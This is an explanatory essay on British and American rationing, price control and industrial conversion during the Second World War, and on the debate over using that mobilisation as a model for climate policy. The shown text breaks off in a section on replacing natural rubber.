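# Wartime rationing and mobilisation as precedents for collective sacrifice: the Second World War and climate policy

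## What governments asked of civilians between 1939 and 1954

During the Second World War, the governments of the main belligerent countries controlled much of what their citizens could buy. They shifted factories, materials and workers from civilian to war production (industrial mobilisation). They rationed some of the remaining goods, limiting how much each person could buy regardless of what he or she could pay. They also set legal maximum prices (price control), raised taxes and conscripted people into the forces. Britain rationed at least one good at all times from September 1939 until mid-1954, and the United States from January 1942 until June 1947. Writers on climate change now cite these years as proof that rich societies can change quickly and share a sacrifice.

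### Why goods ran short

Britain could not feed itself in 1939. Its farms produced less than a third of the available food, and ships brought in about 20 million tons a year, according to the British Geriatrics Society's *As We Once Were*. In *Food coupons and bald mountains*, a paper for the United Nations Human Development Report, Krznaric (2007) puts imports at half of the country's meat, 70 percent of its cheese and sugar, and 90 percent of its cereals and fats. German attacks on merchant ships threatened these imports just as the armed forces and munitions factories needed more cargo space.

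The first food rations came before any serious hunger. Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, told an audience in Manchester in January 1940 that no famine threatened and that Britain was rationing to "save every ton of imports" for munitions and the export trade. Adams and de Zwarte reprint the speech in *Rationing in Britain during World War II*. The historian Mark Roodhouse also ranks shipping space first among the reasons for rationing in *Rationing returns*.

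The shortage of ships became severe in the winter of 1940–41. *The Cost of Increasing Effort* (Hancock and Gowing, 1949), a chapter of the British official history, describes how the government stopped importing fresh and canned fruit and cut the weekly meat ration from 2s. 2d. worth in the autumn to 1s. worth by the end of March. The government also restricted civilian goods. From September 1940 manufacturers could sell the home market only 37½ percent of the cotton and linen goods they had sold a year earlier, and in the spring of 1941 the limit fell to 20 percent. When shops' stocks began to run out, the minister in charge of trade warned the War Cabinet in a memorandum (reproduced in The National Archives' *Rationing of clothing*) that "the better-to-do" would clear the shops and leave little or nothing for the poor.

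Meanwhile people had more money, because the unemployed found work and munitions factories paid well. John Maynard Keynes, then advising the Treasury, calculated in the spring of 1941 that incomes would rise by at least £150 million over the coming financial year while the supply of civilian goods and services would shrink by at least £350 million. Economists called this £500 million of surplus spending power an "inflationary gap". If the government did nothing, the surplus would push prices up or empty the shops.

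The United States had much less to fear for its food. Its first acute shortage was of rubber. *OPA Is Our Battle Line* (1943), a handbook for staff of the Office of Price Administration, records that Japan's conquests in Asia and the Pacific cut off 97 percent of the crude rubber supply. Sugar and coffee ran short because there were too few ships to carry them, and cars, typewriters and bicycles because the government had stopped their production for civilians and sent the steel elsewhere. Only the eastern states, which depended on tankers exposed to submarines, were short of petrol. Officials rationed it in the rest of the country chiefly to save tyres by reducing driving.

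War spending raised national income, which went from about $71 billion in 1939 to almost $161 billion in 1944, according to the Office of Price Administration's *Rationing in World War II* (1946). By the handbook's figures for 1943, Americans had incomes of over $140 billion, but only about $80 billion worth of civilian goods and services was available. After $15 billion in personal taxes and $30 billion in expected savings, they still had $15 billion more than they could spend on those goods and services. Krznaric concludes that American officials feared inflation more than shortages.

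### What each country rationed, and when

| Year | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | September: petrol | |
| 1940 | January: bacon, butter, sugar. March: meat. July: tea, margarine, cooking fat | |
| 1941 | March: jam and other preserves. May: cheese. June: clothing. December: canned meat, fish and beans | |
| 1942 | February: soap. July: sweets. Private motorists lose their basic petrol ration | January: tyres. February: cars. May: sugar, petrol. November: coffee |
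| 1943 | | February: shoes. March: canned and other processed foods, meat, fats, cheese. July: coffee rationing ends |
| 1945 | Private motorists regain a basic petrol ration | Rationing ends for petrol and processed foods (August), meat (November) and tyres (December) |
| 1946–48 | July 1946 to July 1948: bread. November 1947 to April 1948: potatoes | June 1947: sugar rationing ends |
| 1949–50 | Rationing ends for clothing (1949) and soap (1950) | |
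| 1954 | The last food rationing ends | |

Most of the British dates come from the Ministry of Food's 1949 booklet *Rationing in the United Kingdom*, and most of the American ones from the Office of Price Administration. The British government rationed bread only after the war, during a world shortage of cereals. By the time the last controls ended in 1954, political parties had long been arguing over rationing.

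A British government committee under William Beveridge, who had run food control in the First World War, began planning for rationing in 1936, and officials had printed 50 million ration books before Germany invaded Poland. The Americans improvised, and their 1943 handbook for new staff stated, "There are no books or treatises written on the subject," although it borrowed British methods.

American rationing also covered less. Krznaric estimates that by the end of the war it applied to about a third of the value of consumer goods, compared with about half in Britain. The Independent Institute, an American research organisation that favours free markets, puts the American share at about one-seventh, but measures it against all consumer spending.

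### How a ration worked

The simplest kind was the specific ration, a fixed amount of one good per person. Historic UK's *Rationing in World War Two* gives a typical British adult's allowance for one week:

| Food | Weekly amount |
|---|---|
| Bacon and ham | 4 oz (113 g) |
| Other meat | 1s. 2d. worth, about two chops |
| Butter | 2 oz (57 g) |
| Margarine | 4 oz (113 g) |
| Cooking fat | 4 oz (113 g) |
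| Cheese | 2 oz (57 g) |
| Sugar | 8 oz (227 g) |
| Tea | 2 oz (57 g) |
| Milk | 3 pints (1.7 litres) |
| Eggs | 1 fresh, plus some dried egg |

The ration also included a pound of jam every two months and 12 ounces of sweets every four weeks. The amounts changed with supply. In January 1940 the butter ration had been 4 ounces and the sugar ration 12 ounces. Bread, potatoes and other vegetables made up the rest of people's meals.

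To buy butter, a household first registered with a grocer. The grocer cut a counterfoil from each ration book and sent it to the local food office to show how many customers the shop had to supply. The number of registrations determined how much butter the shop received. Each week the grocer cut out the butter coupon, or in later years, when shops were short of staff, cancelled it in ink, so that the customer could not use it twice.

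Clothing was rationed differently, because nobody could predict who would need a coat and who would need shoes. From June 1941 each person had 66 coupons for the year and could use them in any shop. A dress required eleven, according to The National Archives, as well as payment in money. The shopkeeper deposited the eleven coupons in a special coupon account at a bank. To replace the dress, he sent the wholesaler a coupon cheque for eleven along with the ordinary payment. The wholesaler also used coupon cheques to restock from the manufacturer. A shopkeeper who sold a dress without taking coupons would have none with which to replace it, so every trader in the chain had a reason to collect them. Roodhouse credits this banking system to the economist Brian Reddaway.

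The United States adopted a similar system in January 1943. That year a shopper handed over about 30 cents and seven ration points for a pound of bacon, according to the National WWII Museum. The grocer banked the stamps and wrote a "ration check" to his supplier, and the points passed back along the chain in this way to the meat packer, who had to surrender them to the government. Officials called this "flow-back". *The Eagle (1943)*, a newspaper in Cherryville, North Carolina, explained that a ration check authorised a purchase but did not pay for it. Three billion stamps a month passed along the chain, according to the Oregon Secretary of State. They attracted forgers, so the government printed them with ink that glowed under ultraviolet lamps and opened eight regional centres to inspect what the banks sent in.

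Clothing coupons and bacon stamps are both examples of points rationing, in which the government gives each person an allowance of points to spend across a group of goods and sets a points price for each item. Britain extended this method to food after a price freeze failed. In January 1941 the Ministry of Food froze the prices of about twenty groceries without rationing them, and they quickly became hard to find. Shoppers complained, especially because the rich could still eat well on unrationed luxuries. Economists in the War Cabinet Offices pressed for a points system, which Germany already used, but most of the ministry's own advisers thought it unworkable. Hancock and Gowing report that a cabinet committee overruled the ministry, and that the public approved at once when the scheme opened on 1 December 1941.

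Each ration-book holder received sixteen points a month at first and later twenty, according to *The Kitchen Front*. The ministry could raise the number of points needed for tins in high demand and lower it for those that sold slowly, but nobody had a right to any particular tin. Reddaway compared specific rations to a set meal and points to dining à la carte, where the choice was wider but a dish might be unavailable. He thought specific rations were safer for essential foods and petrol.

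British officials started from equal portions and adjusted them for need, a principle that wartime publicity called "fair shares". Expectant mothers and children under five could have a pint of milk a day at a reduced price or, in hardship, free. In 1949 farm workers and others without a canteen received 12 ounces of cheese a week instead of the usual 2, and vegetarians could give up their meat and bacon for the same cheese ration. American rules tied some goods more closely to need. Everyone had the same sugar ration, but a driver with a long journey to work could apply for extra petrol, and anyone who wanted a new tyre or car had to prove need and get a certificate from a local board.

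Neither country let people sell their unused rations. In wartime Britain, a mother who sold her spare clothing coupons broke the law and took part in the black market. Several proposals for carbon rationing would allow people to sell what they don't use, which economists call a tradable ration.

The British government did not ration everything. It left beer unrationed because it wanted the tax revenue. Conservative opposition prevented coal rationing, so ministers had to ask people to save fuel voluntarily and to bathe in no more than five inches of water.

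### Who ran the system, and what else it demanded

In Britain the Ministry of Food bought, priced and rationed food, with the help of some 1,400 local committees. The Board of Trade, the ministry for commerce, handled clothing and most other consumer goods. In the United States the War Production Board divided scarce materials among manufacturers, giving priority to war plants. It delegated consumer rationing to the Office of Price Administration (OPA), which also controlled prices and rents. The War Production Board, or another agency responsible for a commodity, told the OPA when to start rationing it and how much civilians could have, and the OPA decided how to distribute it. In April 1942 the OPA froze most prices at the highest level each seller had charged that March.

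Volunteers did much of the work of rationing in the United States. More than 5,600 local boards issued petrol coupons and tyre certificates, and schoolteachers handed out ration books to a population of about 130 million. In June 1945, over 100,000 volunteers worked on rationing alongside about 27,000 paid employees.

Rationing was one of several demands on civilians. In April 1941 the British Chancellor raised the standard rate of income tax from 8s. 6d. to 10s. in the pound (from 42.5 to 50 percent) and lowered the allowances so far that 3¼ million people became taxpayers for the first time. He promised to repay part of the extra tax after the war. Savings campaigners went into offices, factories and schools to raise more money. The American government also raised taxes and asked people to put at least a tenth of their earnings into war bonds, which were loans to the state. Officials in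 both countries used rationing as well as taxes, the British partly because they thought higher taxes would work too slowly and fall most heavily on the poor.

Britain and the United States both conscripted men for the forces. British ministers could also direct civilians to particular jobs, and from the end of 1941 they conscripted young unmarried women for the services or war work. The Office of Price Administration expected the American war industries and armed forces to have absorbed 30 to 35 million people by the end of 1943. Moving workers into the war effort could make it harder to supply the fair ration that governments had promised. In September 1941 the British authorities ordered all women aged twenty to twenty-five out of the clothing industry. Clothes became so scarce that the Ministry of Labour had to let firms that mainly made "utility" clothing, an essential range, keep these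 women unless it first supplied replacement workers. Families also saved scrap metal, paper and kitchen waste for salvage drives.

Britain began rationing petrol within three weeks of declaring war, and the United States was rationing tyres less than two months after Pearl Harbor. Nearly all American rationing had ended by the end of 1945, though price controls lasted into 1946. Rationing in Britain lasted almost fifteen years. Anyone who offers this history as a model for cutting emissions has to address whether a society can change this fast and whether its people will accept the change for long.

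## What climate writers take from the war, and what their critics reject

Environmental writers have been proposing a wartime response to climate change since 2001. *A Comparative Review of Climate Mobilization Plans* (Korhonen and Karvinen, 2021) lists fourteen books, papers and reports published between then and 2020. All fourteen support some form of climate mobilisation, in which a government cuts emissions by directing the economy on a wartime scale. Like supporters of the better-known Green New Deal, the mobilisation writers want heavy public investment in clean energy, but they would also have governments plan production directly and, if necessary, use emergency powers.

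### The argument and its four claims

Climate writers who cite the war start from an undisputed fact, the speed of the American mobilisation. In *The one degree war plan*, Randers and Gilding (2010) point out that the United States raised its defence spending from 1.6 percent of national output in 1940 to 32 percent within three years, although private companies ran its factories and its government had to win elections. Korhonen and Karvinen call this an "existence proof", because one real case is enough to show that a market democracy can redirect its economy quickly. Most of the wartime projects used technology that engineers already had, and these writers believe that wind turbines, solar panels and electric vehicles are also ready. They conclude that rich countries lack only the decision to act.

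This argument contains four claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. The capacity claim is that governments can convert industry within years instead of decades. The consent claim is that people accept limits on what they buy when they believe they are in danger. The fairness claim is that equal shares make those limits acceptable. The duration claim is that a society can keep up the effort for as long as the problem lasts. The Australian climate centre Breakthrough combines the consent and fairness claims when it says that wartime populations accepted rationing because they understood it as "fair and necessary".

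The wartime precedent is most convincing as evidence of industrial capacity. A factory that could switch from cars to bombers can presumably switch to wind turbines, whatever the reason for the order, but people's willingness to go without may depend much more on why they are asked.

Korhonen and Karvinen also maintain that the American mobilisation involved "practically no sacrifice" by the general population. If they are right, civilians gave up less during conversion than planners had feared, which strengthens the capacity claim. But the American case would then be poor evidence that people will accept limits, so advocates of rationing would have to look to Britain for support.

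### The proposals

The earliest proposals contained little detail. Korhonen and Karvinen identify a 2001 article by Dennis Bartels as the first explicit one. Bartels wrote mainly about Canada and proposed in general terms that governments treat climate change as they had treated the war. The New Economics Foundation's British pamphlet *An Environmental War Economy* (2001) presented the war as a precedent for changing how people in rich countries live. In *Climate Code Red* (2008), the Australians David Spratt and Philip Sutton recalled how American car production lines switched to making tanks while the government introduced price controls and rationing. Green Left's *Climate change*, a review of their book, describes government-run public works as central to their programme.

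In the 2009 edition of *Plan B*, the American environmental writer Lester Brown wanted the world to cut its net carbon dioxide emissions by 80 percent by 2020, while also ending poverty and stabilising the population. The book's last chapter, *Can We Mobilize Fast Enough?*, concentrates on the wartime car industry, whose executives hoped to keep making cars and add weapons until the government banned the sale of new cars. Brown treats the rationing of tyres, petrol and sugar as a way to free materials for the war. He also acknowledges that the wartime restructuring was temporary and that the one he wanted would have to last, which makes the duration claim essential to his plan.

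Jorgen Randers, a Norwegian academic, and Paul Gilding, a former head of Greenpeace International, described in much more detail what a "climate war" would demand. They expected the public to recognise the crisis before 2020 and assumed a start in 2018. Their plan would halve the world's annual greenhouse gas emissions in the first five years, from the equivalent of 56 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to 28 billion. Governments would close 1,000 of the dirtiest coal power plants, fit another 1,000 with equipment to capture and store their carbon dioxide, and halve logging. The closures would reduce the electricity supply by about a sixth, so governments would ration power and ask people to turn their heating down, or their cooling up, by one or two degrees. They would also ration petrol, as the Americans did in the war, and set special speed limits for cars that burned it. Airlines would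 lose a tenth of their capacity each year until half the world's aircraft stood idle.

A "climate war command" of the participating countries would manage the money from a carbon tax, which would rise from $20 a tonne in the first year to $100 in the fifth. Half of the revenue would be shared equally among the world's people. Randers and Gilding put each person's share at $45 a year at first and $225 by the end. The second figure looks too high, since they expected the tax to raise $1,900 billion in the fifth year, and half of that is about $120 each for eight billion people. Rationing would also guarantee everyone a minimum of food, power and fuel.

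After the five-year war, countries would spend fifteen years bringing net emissions to zero and the rest of the century removing carbon dioxide from the air. Randers and Gilding estimated that the war would use 5 to 10 percent of annual output and lower average disposable income by a similar proportion. Their plan depends on all four claims being true of most of the world. Their starting date passed without a climate war, which counts against their confidence that mounting evidence would make one inevitable.

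In *Is wartime mobilisation a suitable policy model for rapid national climate mitigation?*, Delina and Diesendorf (2013) asked how a government would run such a programme. They assumed consent at the outset by imagining that a sudden climate disaster had already moved governments to act. As the journalist David Roberts described their plans in Grist, a new ministry would set and enforce production goals for renewable energy, and a separate body answering to parliament would oversee the ministry and specify when its special powers began and ended. In a later book, *Strategies for Rapid Climate Mitigation*, Delina (2016) compared the cost of such programmes to an insurance premium. He proposed giving high-emission countries 15 to 20 years to decarbonise and poor, low-emission countries up to 35.

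The American campaigner Bill McKibben took the comparison to a wider public in *A World at War*, an article for *The New Republic*. McKibben (2016) insisted that climate change is literally a world war. He relied on calculations by Tom Solomon, a retired engineer who had overseen the building of a large semiconductor plant. Solomon reckoned that the United States would need 6,448 gigawatts of clean generating capacity by 2050 to replace fossil fuels. At the 2015 pace of 16 gigawatts a year, that would take about 400 years. To finish on time, the country would need 295 solar-panel factories, each producing a gigawatt of panels a year, and a similar effort for wind turbines. In the busiest years, builders would have to put up 30 solar and 15 wind factories.

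McKibben uses the war mainly as an example of what a country can produce. He wanted the government to pay for factories and direct production as it had then, and he expected new jobs and cleaner air. He asked for little of the self-denial in Randers and Gilding's plan.

Ezra Silk, co-founder of the American campaign group The Climate Mobilization, asked for much more in *Victory Plan* (Silk, 2016). He wanted the United States to eliminate its net emissions by 2025, a target it missed by a wide margin. His measures included "fair shares" rationing of greenhouse gas emissions, wartime-style taxes and a move towards plant-based diets. An essay supporting his plan, ZNetwork's *If There's a World War II-Style Climate Mobilization*, explains that green factories alone would not be enough because consumers would have to manage with less energy and fewer materials, and everyone would still need a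 sufficient share. The Democratic Party borrowed the language in its 2016 platform, promising to mobilise "on a scale not seen since World War II".

In *A Good War* (2020), the Canadian writer Seth Klein makes fairness central. He describes how Canada's wartime government surveyed what it needed and what the country's factories could make, and he proposes a similar inventory now. He thinks a fair transition would probably require rationing. Under his plan, workers in the fossil fuel industries would get income support, retraining or early retirement, and the government would limit profits. Klein argues that memories of profiteering in the First World War almost ruined the mobilisation for the Second. Korhonen and Karvinen see his book as part of a trend towards discussing inequality within rich countries, which the earliest writers had hardly mentioned.

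In *Corona, Climate, Chronic Emergency* (2020), Andreas Malm wanted to add a second historical comparison with "war communism", the Bolsheviks' emergency rule in Soviet Russia. As Korhonen and Karvinen summarise him, the state would need wide emergency powers to confront the companies and investors who profit from delay. Malm believed the public already favoured stronger climate policy, and that cutting emissions would never require anything as unpleasant as the COVID-19 lockdowns. He therefore asked less of ordinary consumers and more of the state.

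| Proposal | Main measures | Claims it most needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bartels, 2001 | General wartime-style mobilisation | Capacity |
| Spratt and Sutton, 2008 | Public works and conversion of industry | Capacity, consent |
| Brown, 2009 | Permanent restructuring of the economy | Capacity, duration |
| Randers and Gilding, 2010 | Five-year "climate war", rationing, carbon tax | All four |
| Delina and Diesendorf, 2013 | Transition ministry with a watchdog | Capacity, consent |
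| McKibben, 2016 | Publicly financed factories for clean energy | Capacity |
| Silk, 2016 | Net zero within a decade, emissions rationing | All four |
| Klein, 2020 | Economic planning, profit limits, help for workers | Capacity, consent, fairness |
| Malm, 2020 | State action against fossil fuel interests | Capacity, duration |

### The missing enemy

Hugh Rockoff, an economic historian at Rutgers University, doubts that people will make wartime sacrifices without a human enemy. Rockoff (2016), in *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model for Coping with Climate Change*, supposes that people will even give their lives when other humans attack their territory, but thinks it "not at all clear" that they would do as much against a non-human threat. He admits that this is an assumption about psychology. McKibben concedes that carbon and methane are "neither sentient nor evil". He tries to make up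 for the lack of a human enemy with talk of sieges and saboteurs, and with the claim that drought helped to undermine the Syrian government. Reason's *Climate War* disputes that evidence, citing researchers who found that an earlier study had greatly overestimated the number of Syrians displaced by drought.

Gilding answers in his foreword to Silk's plan that events such as the attack on Pearl Harbor are symbolic moments in a change that a movement has already begun. Silk and Klein add that politicians and newspapers worked deliberately to create a sense of emergency. McKibben observes that the ships and planes that won the Battle of Midway in 1942 all dated from before Pearl Harbor. He wanted the next president to use executive action to stop drilling on public land without waiting for a similar shock.

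These replies are persuasive about weapons but weaker on civilian limits. Britain and the United States began rationing only after they had entered the war, and American factories went on making private cars until February 1942. Early preparation is therefore good evidence of capacity but weak evidence of public consent. Brown thought a climate Pearl Harbor would probably come too late. He preferred what he called the sandwich model, in which a strong popular movement pushes from below and sympathetic leaders act from above.

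### Benefits that come later and elsewhere

Roberts raised a different difficulty in Grist. He argued that past emissions had already determined most of the next fifty years of climate change, so people who made sacrifices now would be making them for future generations. He could easily imagine the public never agreeing to that. Even a disaster might lead voters to demand something other than emissions cuts. Diesendorf, in an article quoted on the *Laurence Delina* page of the campaign website Climate Emergency Declaration, warned that both vested interests and people with genuine concerns would press governments to build sea walls or try geoengineering. A sea wall protects the town that pays for it, while the benefit of cutting a town's emissions is spread across the whole world.

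Randers and Gilding proposed starting with China, the United States and the European Union, which by the pair's figures produced half of the world's emissions. These powers could put tariffs on countries that refused to join. The plan is close to what worries Kester and Sovacool in *Torn between war and peace* (2017), a critique of Delina and Diesendorf's work. According to Korhonen and Karvinen, Kester and Sovacool fear that talk of war will militarise climate policy and lead countries to treat one another as rivals when they need to cooperate.

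Other advocates say the benefits would come sooner than Roberts supposed. McKibben cites estimates that a worldwide switch to renewable energy would prevent 4 to 7 million deaths from air pollution a year and create a net two million jobs in the United States. Korhonen and Karvinen add that solar panels and batteries become cheaper as factories make more of them, so a fast transition might cost less than a slow one. Gilding considers this the great difference from the war, which demanded enormous sacrifices of life and comfort. He may be right, but then climate policy has less need of a precedent for sacrifice. The precedent matters most for measures such as Randers and Gilding's limits on flying, where people would notice the loss long before the climate improved.

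### Emergency powers

Delina and Diesendorf acknowledged the political limits of their own model. They found that wartime experience offered some useful strategies for finance and labour but had "severe limitations" because it lacked democratic processes. A government would need the support of a large majority of voters before taking emergency powers. Diesendorf thought such support almost guaranteed in a defensive war but unlikely for climate policy in countries with powerful fossil fuel interests. In his doctoral thesis, *Rapid climate mitigation*, Delina concluded that most governments would not act effectively without very strong public pressure.

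Roberts asked what would happen to the powers afterwards. Executives seldom like to give up authority, and climate change has no equivalent of an enemy's surrender to mark the end of the emergency. Delina and Diesendorf's watchdog would deal with this by holding the government to an end date. But Roberts pointed out that the climate will be no less dangerous in ten or twenty years, so an early date might stop the programme before it had succeeded and a late one would leave the emergency in place for a generation. He still preferred planned intervention, because he expected governments facing famine and mass migration in a much hotter world to become more authoritarian anyway.

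Some critics don't accept that these are the only choices. *Militarized climate planning*, an article promoted by the Mercatus Center, argues for polycentric governance, in which many authorities try different policies and learn from the results. *Bold and Fair Climate Mobilization Looks Different from WWII*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, an American research group, defends slow bargaining and uses Germany as its example. Coal regions there protected their industry until the national government formally agreed to compensate them. The institute concedes that Germany should have closed coal plants before nuclear ones if only the climate mattered, but it believes the compromise gave climate policy broader support.

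The wartime United States was also less dictatorial than some of this criticism implies. Rockoff describes it as a functioning democracy in which other concerns still influenced policy and Congress rejected some of the administration's proposals for very high taxes.

### Who else paid for the war

The Breakthrough Institute's main complaint is that climate writers focus on Detroit's wartime production and overlook how the rest of the world experienced the war. Britain declared war on India's behalf in 1939, which infuriated Indian leaders, and colonial troops fought for Britain and France under severe discrimination. In 2011 the leaders of several climate organisations asked Presidents Hu Jintao and Barack Obama for a "wartime-like mobilization", but the Institute notes that in China the Second World War brings to mind eight years of suffering under Japanese invasion. Even the American record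 is mixed. President Roosevelt ordered the desegregation of war industries only after the Black activists A. Philip Randolph and Bayard Rustin had begun organising a march on Washington.

Korhonen and Karvinen agree that the proposals draw almost entirely on the United States and Canada, where the war brought an economic boom for most people who had no one at the front. They mention a Finnish group that chose post-war reconstruction over mobilisation as its model, partly because mobilisation suggests a short break before normal life resumes rather than a long repair.

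Several advocates had already accepted part of this criticism. The Climate Mobilization, in an article published on Resilience, calls the war a "cautionary tale" as well as an inspiring example. Klein and Malm warn against sacrificing a vulnerable group as wartime governments sacrificed "enemy aliens", residents they treated as a threat because of their origins. The Breakthrough Institute doubts that good intentions would be enough, because even without the pressure of an emergency, rich countries have failed to pay reliably into the Green Climate Fund, which supports poorer ones.

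This narrows the fairness claim, though it doesn't affect the capacity claim. British shoppers could receive equal rations while people in the colonies bore burdens they had never agreed to. Fair rationing within one country is therefore weak evidence that countries will share the costs of cutting emissions fairly with one another.

### Companies with something to lose

In 2016 McKibben used an estimate that governments and companies had invested $20 trillion in fossil fuel infrastructure. He expected its owners to defend it, but argued that business had also resisted mobilisation for the Second World War. Henry Ford wanted to keep the United States out of the war, and the US Chamber of Commerce fought Roosevelt's plan to supply Britain with arms. Roosevelt overcame this opposition. His government built factories and leased them to private firms, controlled profits and seized many of the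 companies that refused to follow orders.

Rockoff puts more weight on money. He compares 1942 to the California gold rush, because the government offered high prices for weapons and people hurried to supply them. Government contracts covered a manufacturer's costs and added a profit, and the government paid for much of the new factories and equipment, so firms took almost no risk. Corporate profits after tax and inflation were higher in every year from 1941 to 1944 than in the boom year of 1929. Officials also removed legal obstacles. In December 1941 the Justice Department sued a group of oil and pipeline companies for up to $1.5 billion, then quickly settled on light terms after the companies argued that the case would keep them from building for the war.

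If Rockoff is right, generous contracts could bring many manufacturers into a climate mobilisation, but they would offer less to the owners of oil wells and coal mines. A carmaker that stopped production in 1942 could expect to sell cars again after the war, but an oil company that closed its wells to protect the climate would have to leave them closed. Governments would have to compensate such owners or overrule them, and Malm's proposal is at least aimed at this problem.

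### Rockoff's verdict

Rockoff found reasons for both hope and pessimism in the American war economy. The country had reorganised its industry and moved large numbers of workers without seriously damaging living standards. He thought it could build alternative energy sources as quickly if the government offered enough money, though he limited this to projects using known technology. He also warned that poorer countries might adjust less easily than the United States, where carmakers, for example, were already used to tearing out production lines whenever they introduced a new model.

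Rockoff was pessimistic about the politics because the wartime transformation had depended on an overwhelming consensus that the country faced an immediate threat to its existence. In the United States, only major wars had produced enough agreement for spending on that scale. He called price controls and rationing "wasting assets", meaning that they had considerable public support but would lose it over time. He thought governments might use them in an environmental emergency, but considered them unsuitable for the long-term scarcities that global warming would cause. Heavy borrowing had made sense in the 1940s because the emergency was temporary, but he did not think this reasoning applied to damage that might be permanent. He suggested that the Vietnam or Iraq war would be a better comparison than the Second World War for a policy that cut emissions gradually, at a small cost each year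 until 2050.

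## Production records: how industry was converted

American factories delivered 6,028 military aircraft in 1940, nearly half of them trainers. In 1944 they delivered 95,272, including more than 15,000 heavy bombers. These official figures, from *Aircraft and Equipment*, are typical of the evidence for the capacity claim. Other war industries also grew quickly, but by very different multiples.

| Product | Before | Peak | Increase |
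|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | 6,028 (1940) | 95,272 (1944) | 16 times |
| Ocean-going cargo ships | 0.3 million gross tons (1939) | 18 million gross tons (1943) | 60 times |
| Aluminium | 148,320 tonnes (1939) | 1,043,260 tonnes (1943) | 7 times |
| Synthetic rubber | 3,250 tonnes (1940) | 936,800 tonnes (1945) | 288 times |
| Steel | about 53 million tonnes (1939) | 95 million tonnes a year (March 1944) | 1.8 times |

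The figures for ships, aluminium and rubber come from the historian Mark Wilson, as reproduced by Korhonen and Karvinen. Rockoff gives the figure for peak steel production and its ratio to the 1939 level.

Each multiple depends on the starting year. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* counts 921 warplanes in 1939, which makes the increase more than a hundredfold. Measured from 1941, when factories delivered 19,445, the increase is only fivefold. A count of aircraft also doesn't show how much larger they became, since the weight of fuselages rose 39-fold between 1940 and 1944. Synthetic rubber has the largest multiple because the country had made almost none before the war. Steel was already a giant industry, and its output less than doubled. Steel is therefore a better guide than rubber to how much a large industry might grow.

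### Who paid for the factories

In the spring of 1940 the US Army's air corps had 2,665 planes, while Germany had about 25,000. The Roosevelt administration expected private companies to build the new factories with their own or borrowed money, because military orders were profitable. *The Public Role in Economic Transformation* (Bossie and Mason, 2020) describes how officials gradually gave up this expectation. Companies were wary of investing because the army had suddenly cancelled its orders after the First World War and left them with heavy losses. They had also just come through ten years of depression, civilian sales were recovering, and nobody knew how long the new war would last.

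Officials began with tax relief. A company could normally deduct 5 percent of a building's cost and 10 percent of a machine's from its taxable profits each year. For defence plants the government raised both rates to 20 percent, so a company could write off the whole cost in five years. The relief covered $6.5 billion of projects, about a fifth of private fixed investment during the war. But companies used it mostly for safe projects with an obvious peacetime use, and Bossie and Mason think companies would probably have built many of these anyway.

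Under the Emergency Plant Facilities scheme, a company raised the money and built a plant, and the government then repaid the cost in 60 monthly instalments. After the last instalment the government took possession, and the company could buy the plant back at cost minus depreciation. The instalments began only after the company had finished building, so until then the company and its bank bore the risk that the plant would fail or the war would end early. The scheme also did not suit the armed forces, because they had to repay the full cost from budgets that weapons orders had already stretched. It remained the smallest of the investment programmes.

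In August 1940 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency that had supported business during the Depression, set up a subsidiary called the Defense Plant Corporation. It went on to finance and own about a third of the country's wartime plant and equipment. Its early negotiations with Wright Aeronautical show why it chose ownership. Wright had an order for 12,000 aircraft engines and needed a bigger factory. Officials first offered a loan that Wright would repay as it delivered each engine. The loan would have left Wright in serious financial trouble if the orders had stopped. If they had continued, the government would in effect have paid for a factory that Wright kept. The corporation therefore owned the factory and leased it to Wright for a dollar a year.

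By 1945 the corporation had spent $7.8 billion, including just over $3 billion on the aircraft industry. Total federal investment in war industries was about $20 billion, more than two-thirds of all investment in them. The government paid the entire cost of 22 of the 25 largest plants. In established industries such as steel, existing companies made most of the investment, though often with federal help. In synthetic rubber and uranium enrichment, which had barely existed before the war, the government made essentially all of the investment.

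Small manufacturers also needed to know they would have customers. Machine tools, such as lathes and presses, came mainly from small specialised firms that could not afford to make tools that went unsold. The Defense Plant Corporation paid these firms 30 percent of the price in advance and promised the other 70 percent for any tool they could not sell. It ordered just under $2 billion worth of tools but had to put only $23 million worth into storage. Toolmakers could therefore start work before an aircraft company had placed an order, which by one estimate cut six months from the production of a four-engine bomber.

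### Contracts, bans and scarce metals

Cost-plus contracts guaranteed manufacturers a profit on top of their costs, which removed most of the risk from the orders themselves. Congress tried to limit profits with an excess profits tax and a 1942 law that made companies renegotiate any contract that proved more profitable than expected.

Carmakers were still reluctant to give up a booming civilian market. In late 1940 Walter Reuther, a rising figure in the United Auto Workers union, proposed that the whole industry pool its plants to build military aircraft, with one company making engines, another making other parts and a third assembling the planes. The government did not adopt his plan. When officials pressed carmakers to begin at least some weapons production, executives answered that partial conversion was inefficient and that they could convert quickly when they had to. Rockoff calls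 this argument self-serving but sees some logic in it, because a busy factory already has workers and managers and only needs new production lines. From the summer of 1941 the government issued limitation orders, which first restricted and then banned the production of cars, trucks, refrigerators and many other durable goods.

The armed forces were signing so many contracts that officials feared factories would fill up with half-finished work. The War Production Board tried a system from the First World War that rated each contract A, B, C and so on, and required factories to finish higher-rated work first. But large contractors could pass their ratings on to their suppliers, and they tended to use the highest rating they could justify. Soon so many orders had high ratings that suppliers could no longer use them to decide what to make first. The board added even higher ratings, but contractors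 overused those too.

The board eventually replaced this system with the Controlled Materials Plan, which gave each agency that bought weapons a fixed allotment of steel, copper and aluminium. An agency could sign a contract only if it had enough metal left to complete the order, just as a British family could buy a coat only if it had enough coupons left.

Many historians have praised the plan, but Rockoff doubts that it made much difference. The most serious shortage was of aluminium, and new plants had ended it by the time the plan took effect. There is also some evidence that the Army Air Force ignored the plan for a while, giving the board one set of figures and the aircraft manufacturers another. This is good evidence that the plan did not cause the growth in aluminium production. However, the plan was mainly meant to divide up the metal, and production totals don't measure how well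 it did that.

### Replacing natural rubber

When Japan cut off the supply of natural rubber in early 1942, chemists already knew how to make substitutes. Manufacturers had made good tyres from one, neoprene, in 1934. The German company I.G. Farben had invented another, Buna-S, and Standard Oil had worked out how to mass-produce it. But natural rubber was so cheap that tyre companies would not invest in either. The economist Alexander Field also blames Jesse Jones, the head of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, for being slow to prepare for a shortage that many people had foreseen.

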